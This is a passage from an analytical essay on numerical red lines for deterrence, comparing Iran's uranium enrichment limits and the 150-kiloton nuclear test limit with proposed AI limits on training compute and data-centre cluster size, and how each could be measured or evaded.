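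By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough in theory for one bomb if enriched further, according to B1TV's *Raport secret*, a Romanian report on the agency's findings of late 2024. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons grade* gives the agency's last figure for that stockpile before the attacks of June 2025.

| Date | Enrichment | Stock | Approximate number of bombs, if enriched further | Source |
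|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | 20% | 134.9 kg (as gas) | 0.6 | IAEA |
| November 2013 | 20% | 196 kg (as gas) | 0.8 | IAEA |
| November 2014 | 20% | none as gas | 0 | Iran Watch |
| May 2024 | 20% | 751.3 kg | 5 | Noronha |
| May 2024 | 60% | 142.1 kg | 3 | Noronha |
| October 2024 | 60% | 182.3 kg | 4 | B1TV |
| June 2025 | 60% | 440.9 kg | 10 | Castanet |

By May 2024 Iran had several times as much 20% enriched uranium as Netanyahu had declared intolerable. He was prime minister again, but Israel had not bombed the enrichment plants. In November 2024 Iran offered to stop enlarging its stock of 60% enriched uranium, and inspectors confirmed that it had begun preparing to stop, but seven months later the stock was more than twice as large.

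### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. No announced threshold triggered the attacks. Iran had long since passed the 2012 line, and no inspector had reported a stock of uranium enriched to 90%.

The IAEA's board had also declared Iran in breach of its obligations the day before the attack, and Trump's 60-day period for negotiations had just run out. Netanyahu said that Iran had begun turning its uranium into weapons, a claim that outsiders could not check. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets were meant to deter such an attack. A year earlier, Noronha had listed Hezbollah and Iran's air defences among the things Tehran was relying on. The uranium was a large part of the reason for the war, but the timing fits Israel's opportunity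 to attack better than it fits Iran's stockpile reaching any particular amount.

This record is a problem for anyone who wants to base deterrence on a numerical threshold. Iran crossed the declared line without consequence, and was later attacked even though it had respected the tacit one. In the terms of the first section, p was low for the 2012 line and q turned out to be high for the 90% line.

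The attacks also ended measurement of the enriched stock. Inspectors had visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, but afterwards Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. On 27 February 2026 the agency reported that it could no longer give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again the next day. Trump has said the reason was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which is an aim and does not specify a threshold. A measured increase in the stock cannot have prompted the second war, because nobody could measure it.

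An interim agreement in mid-June 2026 was supposed to open nuclear talks, but it collapsed soon afterwards, according to Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026). In November the IAEA could not account for the 440.9 kg or for another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). It was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran had told the agency about the plant in June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked, the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) reports.

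Iran now refuses to readmit inspectors to the damaged sites until the war ends for good. Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) reports that Iran, China and Russia have also asked for guarantees against further attacks. Iran's government accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for the strikes. Lebovic predicted in 2016 that an attack would leave Iran with even less reason to admit inspectors, whose reports could help to target the next one. Supporters of the 2015 agreement had presented the targeting value of inspections as a benefit, since monitoring would improve America's ability to strike the programme if it had to. Governments asked to open their data centres to inspectors will know that the findings could help an attacker.

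### The 150-kiloton limit

The cap on nuclear test yields raised the problem of measurement, but neither superpower threatened to attack the other over a test. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. From the end of March 1976, it banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, but both governments said in the meantime that they would observe the limit.

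American analysts had to estimate the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists express the strength of the waves as a magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y.

The constants a and b depend on the ground. The mantle under the American test site in Nevada is hot and absorbs much of the signal, while the old, cold rock under Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, carries it well. From tests in hard rock, seismologists have estimated a at about 3.92 and b at 0.81 for Nevada, and a at about 4.45 and b at 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A 150-kiloton test would register a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet test would estimate its yield at more than 460 kilotons, three times the limit.

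Analysts knew that a correction was needed but not how large it should be. Under the treaty, the two sides would exchange geological data and the yields of a few calibration tests only after ratification. In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the evidence was ambiguous but that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". In 1986 the Central Intelligence Agency reportedly revised its method and lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance.

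Even with the right correction, a single estimate was uncertain by about a factor of two at the 95% confidence level, so a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been between 75 and 300. If a government complied with the 150-kiloton limit but tested right up to it, half of those tests would appear to exceed it. If the United States had alleged a violation only when the estimate exceeded 300 kilotons, it would have wrongly accused the Soviet Union after 2.5% of 150-kiloton tests and missed half of all 300-kiloton tests. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, it could have set the threshold at 195 kilotons, kept the same rate of false accusations and caught more than 99% of 300-kiloton tests.

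Averaging over many tests reduces random error but not a mistake about the geology, because that mistake affects every estimate in the same way. Only a measurement at the site could remove it. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American scientists measured a Soviet explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. The American method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole beside the bomb. Electrical pulses were used to measure how quickly the spreading shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, which gave the yield to within about 30%. Each side also recorded the explosions on distant seismometers, so it could compare the seismic estimate with the measurement at the site.

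The two governments then wrote a new protocol that provided for on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. With the protocol in place, the Senate approved the treaty, which entered into force in December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October.

The limit on test yields supports the use of a number more than Iran's enrichment limit does. Both governments had accepted 150 kilotons, so it did not matter that 140 or 160 would have served equally well. Under an understanding attached to the treaty, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Accusations of cheating lost most of their force once the two sides agreed on how to measure yields. But the limit was modest. Both sides went on testing close to it, and designers could still develop larger warheads by testing them at reduced yield. Either government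 would probably have been less accommodating about a limit that stopped it from building a weapon it wanted.

### What the numbers leave out

Lebovic thinks that arguments over such limits are really about the other side's intentions. In the Cold War, American hawks and doves fought over missile counts and treaty loopholes because they disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted and what risks it would run. When Moscow accepted on-site inspections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and later agreed to cut its land-based missiles, the hawks changed their minds about Soviet aims. The counts then stopped mattering, although the Soviet nuclear force had not changed much. He makes the same point about Iran, asking why it attracted so much more attention than Japan and South Korea, whose nuclear industries were more advanced. In his view, tangible indicators distract governments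 from other states' motives, which decide whether they feel threatened.

He applies this to the critics of the 2015 agreement, who assumed both that Iran would cheat at once and that it would wait fifteen years for the caps to expire. Iran would not wait if it were in such a hurry for a bomb, and it would probably not risk cheating if it were willing to wait. Counting centrifuges could not resolve the disagreement about what Iran would do.

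Lebovic's argument explains well which states come under threat. No threshold on computing would lead Washington to treat a British data centre like a Chinese one. The argument is less convincing as a case against numerical limits. Lebovic concedes that intentions are opaque and can change, and how a state responds to a limit is some of the best evidence of them. The Soviets reassured the hawks through concrete concessions on weapons and inspection. Iran's 60% enriched uranium alarmed people partly because, as the IAEA stresses, no other state without nuclear weapons has produced any. Still, Lebovic is right that a line shows a rival how far it can go. The rival can "snuggle up" to the limit, as he puts it, and the deterring state may later feel obliged to act mainly to protect its credibility.

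It is tolerable for a state to stay just under a line if the line is far enough from the danger. The 2015 caps were designed to give a year's warning, whereas the 2012 line left a few months or weeks. Lebovic also considers a nuclear test as a red line, and finds it hard to miss or misread. But by the time of its first test, a state could have hidden enough uranium for several more bombs.

Limits on AI would be harder to measure. Inspectors can check how much uranium goes into a plant against how much comes out. At Natanz in 2012 they verified that Iran had fed in 85,644 kg of natural uranium gas since 2007 and produced 7,451 kg at up to 5%. A training run leaves no material to weigh. It produces a file of parameters, which a company can copy at will and whose size does not reveal how much computing went into it. Iran could also dilute its uranium to get back under a limit, with inspectors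 watching. In November 2026 its foreign minister was still talking about a "fair solution" for the material, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran's Araghchi seeks diplomatic end to war; Trump deems proposed terms unacceptable* (2026). A developer cannot undo computing that it has already done, and if it deleted the model, nobody abroad could be sure that it had kept no copy.

Uranium limits also depend on an existing inspectorate with a legal right to visit, which computing lacks, and on a military use that everyone recognises. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of uranium-235, so negotiators could work backwards from 25 kg to a cap of 300 kg of gas. Nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous AI system, and the amount would probably change from year to year as training methods improve.

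Finally, Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond to the attacks with, but it still closed the Strait of Hormuz and, according to Vice President JD Vance, caused the Republicans to lose the midterm elections. China could retaliate far more strongly, so an American government would have stronger reasons to overlook a Chinese breach or to doubt its own measurements.

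## Total training compute as the red line

Lawmakers who wanted a numerical threshold for AI have mostly chosen total training compute. A developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet say what the finished model will be able to do. But a foreign government would have to estimate it from outside, and both sides would have to agree on which operations count.

### How analysts estimate it

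Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two methods of estimating training compute, one based on hardware and one on the design of the model. The hardware method is the formula given in the first section. Utilisation, the share of peak speed actually used, is typically 30% to 50% for large runs, according to *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of AI models. The rest is lost while chips wait for data from memory or from each other.

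Take a cluster of 100,000 H100s. At about 40% utilisation each delivers 4 × 10^14 operations a second at 16-bit precision, the number format that analysts usually assume, and the cluster delivers 4 × 10^19. To reach 10^26 FLOP it needs

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. At 30% utilisation it would take 39 days, and at 50% it would take 23.

Anyone who knows the model's design can count the operations instead:

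training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters that trains once on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in this calculation.

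Both methods need facts that companies often don't publish. When a developer has published its hardware, training time and number format, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval runs from a third of its estimate to three times the estimate. The margin can widen to a factor of 10 when some details are ambiguous, and it is a factor of 31 when the estimate rests on plausible ranges for unpublished figures. The estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is in the least certain group because it depends on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time.

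Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP and an intelligence agency's estimates have a tenfold margin of error, compared with only about a factor of two for American analysts of Soviet nuclear tests. To wrongly accuse no more than 5% of the developers that stop exactly at the limit, the agency could act only on estimates above 10^27 FLOP. It would then miss half of the runs that used 10^27, ten times the limit. An agency with a source inside the company would make much more accurate estimates than Epoch, which works from public information, but deterrence would then depend on having that source.

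A cluster's size gives only an upper bound on the compute used for training. The cluster in the example could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year, which might be used for one training run far above the limit, a dozen runs just below it, or answering customers' questions.

### The numbers already in use

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is less capable than its compute suggests, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones.

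A lower threshold, 10^23, indicates which models count as general-purpose and so need technical documentation and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that this is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission changed the figure after a public consultation because it decided that the smallest models among its original examples came from universities and non-profits and were not the kind the law was meant to cover.

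In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, uses the same threshold. It requires developers who train models above the threshold to disclose information about them and report serious safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same threshold from January 2027 and, like the other two measures, does not prohibit training larger models.

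*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Member states would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Developers of any run above 10^22 FLOP would have to submit their code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The draft also limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100-equivalents. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project itself.

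| Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 100,000-chip cluster | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 4 minutes | MIRI draft: disclosure and inspectors' approval |
| 10^23 | 42 minutes | EU: documentation duties. MIRI draft: ban on further training of an existing model |
| 10^24 | 7 hours | MIRI draft: ban on new training |
| 10^25 | 3 days | EU: presumption of systemic risk |
| 10^26 | 29 days | US order (revoked): reports to the government. California and New York: disclosure and incident reports |

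### Whether a power of ten is a focal point

All these limits are powers of ten. Schelling's test for a tacit limit was whether people who wrote down a rule separately would write the same one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does something a little like this by comparing eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which limit training compute, to 10^24, 10^25, 10^27 and 10^27. The proposals' writers were not trying to match each other, so this is a weak test, but it suggests that people agree on using a power of ten and can still differ a thousandfold on which one.

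Roundness explains why nobody proposes 8 × 10^25, and it would help a negotiator who had settled on 10^26 to resist 1.1 × 10^26. But every power of ten is just as round, and none has a feature that the others lack. The players in Schelling's map game had the same problem with crossroads, which were easy to see, but there were too many for players to know which one to meet at.

The best case for 10^26 is precedent. The American order used it first, then two US states copied it, much as Schelling's players chose the letter R once somebody had suggested it. But the EU's 10^25 is a rival precedent, and neither number came out of talks with China. Developers have also already passed 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above it. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start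 of 2030. A country that drew a red line at 10^26 now would be telling companies to stop something they already do. This is compellence, which is harder than deterrence. A line at 10^27 or 10^28 could still be a deterrent threat, but no existing law uses either threshold.

Even if governments agree on a power of ten, they need to define an operation. Epoch counts every operation alike, whatever its precision. MIRI's draft uses the higher of the raw total and the equivalent number of 16-bit operations. If a 32-bit operation counts as two 16-bit ones, a run of 6 × 10^25 operations at 32 bits is below 10^26 on Epoch's count and above it on MIRI's. Governments could settle this in an annex, as the superpowers eventually settled how to measure nuclear test yields, but public warnings from one government to another leave out this sort of detail.

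Being arbitrary would not by itself make the compute limit unworkable, since the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was arbitrary too. But a 150-kiloton bomb released as much energy in 1990 as in 1976, whereas a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is more capable every year.

### Algorithmic progress

Better model designs, data and training procedures keep reducing the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Peter Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI treaty with three others.

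If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a run of L operations carried out t years from now will produce what would take

L × g^t

operations today. With g at 3, a limit of 10^26 FLOP allows nine times as much in two years, and with g at 6 it allows 36 times as much. To go on forbidding what it forbids now, the deterring state would have to divide the limit by the same amount.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | What 10^26 FLOP will be worth in two years, in today's terms | Limit needed in two years to match today's 10^26 | Time until the limit must fall tenfold |
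|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The highest rate may hold for particular abilities over short periods, but it is hard to believe as a lasting average. After three years at that rate, 16 H100s could train a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP in less than a day. Even at the lowest rate, a limit would have to fall about tenfold every two years to cover the same capabilities, and nobody knows which rate applies. After two years, the limit equivalent to today's 10^26 FLOP could be anywhere from 2.8 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a 400-fold range.

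Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the slower rate. They worry more about a sudden improvement than about steady progress, which would give plenty of warning that the limit was going out of date. A company could also keep such an improvement secret. The deterring state, relying on the industry average, would then underestimate what that company could do with a given amount of compute.

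### Compute spent elsewhere

A limit on total training compute works best if most of a model's ability comes from one very large training run. That was roughly true until 2024. In 2025, analysts at Epoch concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier, although GPT-5 was more capable. This is an inference, because OpenAI has published neither figure. The analysts thought OpenAI had found it quicker to do much more reinforcement learning on a smaller base model than to train a bigger one. They expected later models to use more compute again as post-training came to need more of it.

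Total training compute can rise only modestly even when additional post-training greatly improves a model. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP on the first run and 1% of that on post-training. If it then uses 20 times as much compute for post-training and gets a much better model, the total rises by 19%, from 5.05 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning, which is post-training on a modest amount of new data, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

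Developers can also shift compute from training to use. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a user can have a model try many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. These figures are illustrative, but it is well established that compute during use can replace some training compute. Neither the EU's threshold nor the old American one counts it. The paper also lists three ways to keep a strong model's training total down: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing one.

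*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the weighted logarithms of training compute and inference compute. With equal weights, a model trained on 10^24 FLOP that gets 100 times as much compute per task would score the same as one trained on 10^26. The measure probably tracks capability better than training compute does, but it would make a poor red line because whoever runs the model decides how much compute each task gets and can change it at any time. A developer that had stopped training safely below the line could end up above it because a customer ran the model with more compute.

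An outsider could hardly check such a measure either. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of AI models and finds that fifteen use commercial technology. Ansari finds none adequate against a capable state running the model itself, which is the case that matters for a threat between great powers. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, and a second person checked only seven of them. Still, it is hard to see what would force a government to reveal the workings of its own computers.

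Barnett's partial answer is that if a model is dangerous only with an enormous amount of compute when it is used, it will have to run on large clusters, which a government might be watching anyway. This helps against a model that needs weeks of computing for each hard problem, but not if a little extra time for each task, multiplied across ordinary hardware, is enough to make a model dangerous.

### Adding up successive runs

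Developers usually continue training models they already have, so a limit on total compute needs a rule for adding runs together, and the existing rules differ. Epoch AI includes the base model's training compute in its total but records fine-tuning separately. California's law adds the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the EU guidelines, explains that any further training by the original developer, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the law firm Freshfields reports that the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic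 risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes.

The one-third threshold suits a regulator that does not want to burden a small firm for adapting someone else's model. As a red line, it could be evaded. If four companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, the model would end up with 2.2 times its original compute, but none of the four would have passed the threshold. A government could arrange this deliberately, so the deterring state would have to count all the compute used to train a model, whoever did the training.

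Counting all training compute creates the opposite problem, because the total can only rise. Suppose a company has trained a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and uses another 2 × 10^24 a month on updates to fix errors and add recent knowledge. The model's total reaches 10^26 FLOP in the tenth month, through an update no different from the previous nine. The company could avoid this by starting a new model, at much greater expense, but then a limit meant to slow AI development would encourage large new training runs.

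MIRI's draft treats any further training of existing models as post-training, subject to the lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. The reason, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. Governments cannot stop people from using those models, but they might be able to limit how much people change them.

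The draft sets each limit per run and has no rule for adding up runs on the same model. A developer could therefore stay below the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP each time and still put nearly 10^24 FLOP into one model over a hundred runs. The limit on chips closes this gap. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s need 18 days for 10^22 FLOP, so a hundred such runs would take about five years, and larger clusters would be inspected. Without inspectors, a state relying on deterrence would face salami tactics, a series of small steps that each look like ordinary software maintenance.

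### The case for using the number anyway

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and the best-known critic of compute thresholds, has called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. The people who chose the thresholds mostly concede this. The European Commission describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and uses it because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single figure that companies can estimate fairly easily. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

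This argument is stronger for deterrence than for regulation because a regulator can test a finished model and withdraw it from sale, while a state that fears the model itself has to act before the model exists. At that point, chips and operations are among the few things it can measure. The state also loses its large target once training ends. Barnett says that training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model.

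A limit can also allow for algorithmic progress by starting low. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10^28 FLOP to train with today's methods. A limit of 10^27 leaves a tenfold margin, which lasts 25 months if the compute required falls threefold a year and 15 months if it falls sixfold. A limit of 10^24 leaves a 10,000-fold margin, which lasts more than eight years at the slower rate and about five at the faster one. MIRI's draft follows this reasoning, with a limit a little below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the leading edge in mid-2025.

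The draft cites arms treaties that set limits below what the parties already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, the naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. But they did so by agreement, and a state that only threatened its rival could hardly expect it to shut down most of its AI industry.

A developer can also break a low limit quickly. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site of that size would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, while a run of 10^27 on the 100,000-chip cluster would take more than nine months. With the low limit, the deterring state has almost no time to notice a violation and respond. The high limit gives it that time but leaves far less margin if training methods improve.

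MIRI's researchers would protect the margin by restricting research into better training methods, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months requires some restriction of this kind. The MIRI researchers estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview them. Such interviews may be feasible under a treaty that both governments want. A state acting alone could not question a rival's scientists, and it would have to threaten sabotage over research into training methods.

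The remaining option is to lower the limit over time. EU law already requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when technology makes it necessary. MIRI's draft treaty would let the head of its technical body change a limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

A deterring state would have no such procedure, and each reduction would be a new threat. Suppose it announced a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and its rival obeyed and built its business on runs of 9 × 10^25. Two years later, after threefold annual progress, the deterring state would have to cut the limit to about 10^25. The rival's ordinary runs would then be eight or nine times over the limit, although it had done nothing new. The rival would learn that restraint does not keep it safe, which raises q (from the first section) and weakens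 the threat.

The deterring state could instead publish a timetable at the start, for example a tenfold cut every two years. Its rival could plan around that, and the limits would be round numbers. The timetable would be about right if the compute needed fell threefold a year. If it fell sixfold a year, then after four years the limit would have dropped by a factor of 100 when it should have dropped by a factor of about 1,300. The deterring state would then have to either tolerate a model it had meant to prevent or attack a project that was within the published limit.

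## Cluster size as the red line, and training spread over many sites

Other countries cannot observe the calculations in a training run, but the largest runs need buildings that draw as much electricity as a city and take a year or two to construct. A state could therefore set its red line at a cluster size, which would limit what a developer can train. Choosing that size would be hard because companies already run enormous clusters for ordinary business, and some developers have begun to train one model at several sites.

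### What outsiders can measure

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment reveals roughly how much computing hardware it can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts make the estimate from satellite images, permits and company statements. Rows of cooling units with fans on top, lines of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans, and work out each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then

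IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity the computing hardware itself can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. In Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts saw seven cooling towers at a Google building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. They estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit.

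Analysts estimate the number of chips at a site by dividing its IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. They often have to infer the type of chip from the owner's purchases, so they know a site's power better than its computing capacity.

About 80% of the power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 95% of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.7, a much tighter margin than the factors of 3 to 31 for estimates of training compute. If a state set a limit of 1,000 MW and wanted to wrongly accuse no more than 2.5% of the sites exactly at the limit, it could act on any estimate above about 1,700 MW.

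Some mistakes are larger. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin and estimated its power at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of its size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Satellite images are most useful for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane that April showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre, which had permission for 15. The company began removing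 the extra ones after public complaints. Outsiders had checked a numerical limit by counting, but xAI had to answer to a local permit authority and would not have to answer to a foreign government. Satellite images show little more than the staff's cars once a data centre is working, and are a poor way to find unreported sites.

Chip sales provide a separate check. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) describes a count of all AI chips sold, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a similar effort to trace chips to countries using customs and production data. Comparing chips sold with chips located is roughly like the IAEA's accounting for uranium. By 6 November 2026, Epoch AI had located about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. Even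 at 78%, more than three million of the 15 million H100-equivalents would be missing, twice the capacity of the largest known site. Epoch relies mostly on public sources and concentrates on large sites that opened since 2024, so an intelligence agency should be able to locate a larger share.

### A limit on very large sites

A cluster limit would most obviously go near the top of the size range, where sites are easiest to find. The figures below are Epoch AI's for late November 2026, except the one for the Chinese site, which comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

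| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |
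| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

In September 2024 the largest site had about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If a government had then set a limit of one million, ten times the record, two American sites would now exceed it. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that rate a tenfold margin lasts 23 months. By June 2026 about 25 of the sites Epoch AI tracks had passed 100,000. They belonged to cloud companies, social networks and AI developers, and two were in China and Malaysia.

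By these estimates, Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have both passed a gigawatt, which might otherwise seem a natural focal point because the industry talks in gigawatts and a power station is easy to picture. Capacity is also growing in larger steps. The estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 MW on 6 November to 1,246 MW later that month. Whether SpaceXAI had switched on more chips or the analysts had revised their figure, the 300 MW increase was nearly twice the capacity of Huawei's whole site at Horinger.

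A deterring state could still choose a power limit that no site has reached. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, so a limit of 2,500 MW would be a deterrent threat rather than a demand to shut something down. The deterring state would also get far more warning than it would of a training run, because companies apply for permits, clear land and put up roofs long before they install chips. It could complain at each stage.

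A cluster-size limit that spares the sites companies are already building also permits training runs ten or a hundred times larger than any threshold now in law. If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on one training run at 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the run would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 20 days. At 1,200 H100-equivalents per MW, the finished Wisconsin site would take about three and a half months to reach 10^28 FLOP.

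A limit on cluster size could be set in megawatts or in H100-equivalents. Outsiders can estimate megawatts more reliably than chips, but a site that draws more power does not always have more computing capacity. New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene and has less capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. At those rates, each megawatt at the record site supports about 40% more computing every year, so a fixed limit in megawatts would gradually allow more computing. A limit in H100-equivalents would keep allowing the same amount, but the deterring state would need to know which chips were inside.

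Size also sets only an upper limit on use, since average power use is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. Satellite images don't show whether a site is training models or serving customers. In June, Epoch AI listed three users for Colossus 2: its owner SpaceXAI, SpaceXAI's competitor Anthropic, and the coding company Cursor. A state that bombed the site to stop one company's training run would also disrupt the other two. A site may contain more than one cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as a single site if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them.

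Finally, a single limit would affect the United States and China very differently. Huawei's Horinger site has about 5% of the capacity of Colossus 2, and the largest Chinese site in the June data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents. A limit of 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore forbid several American sites and no Chinese ones. China could propose it without giving anything up, and the United States would have good reason to refuse. If the United States proposed a limit low enough to restrain China, American companies would already exceed it many times over.

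### The 16-chip limit

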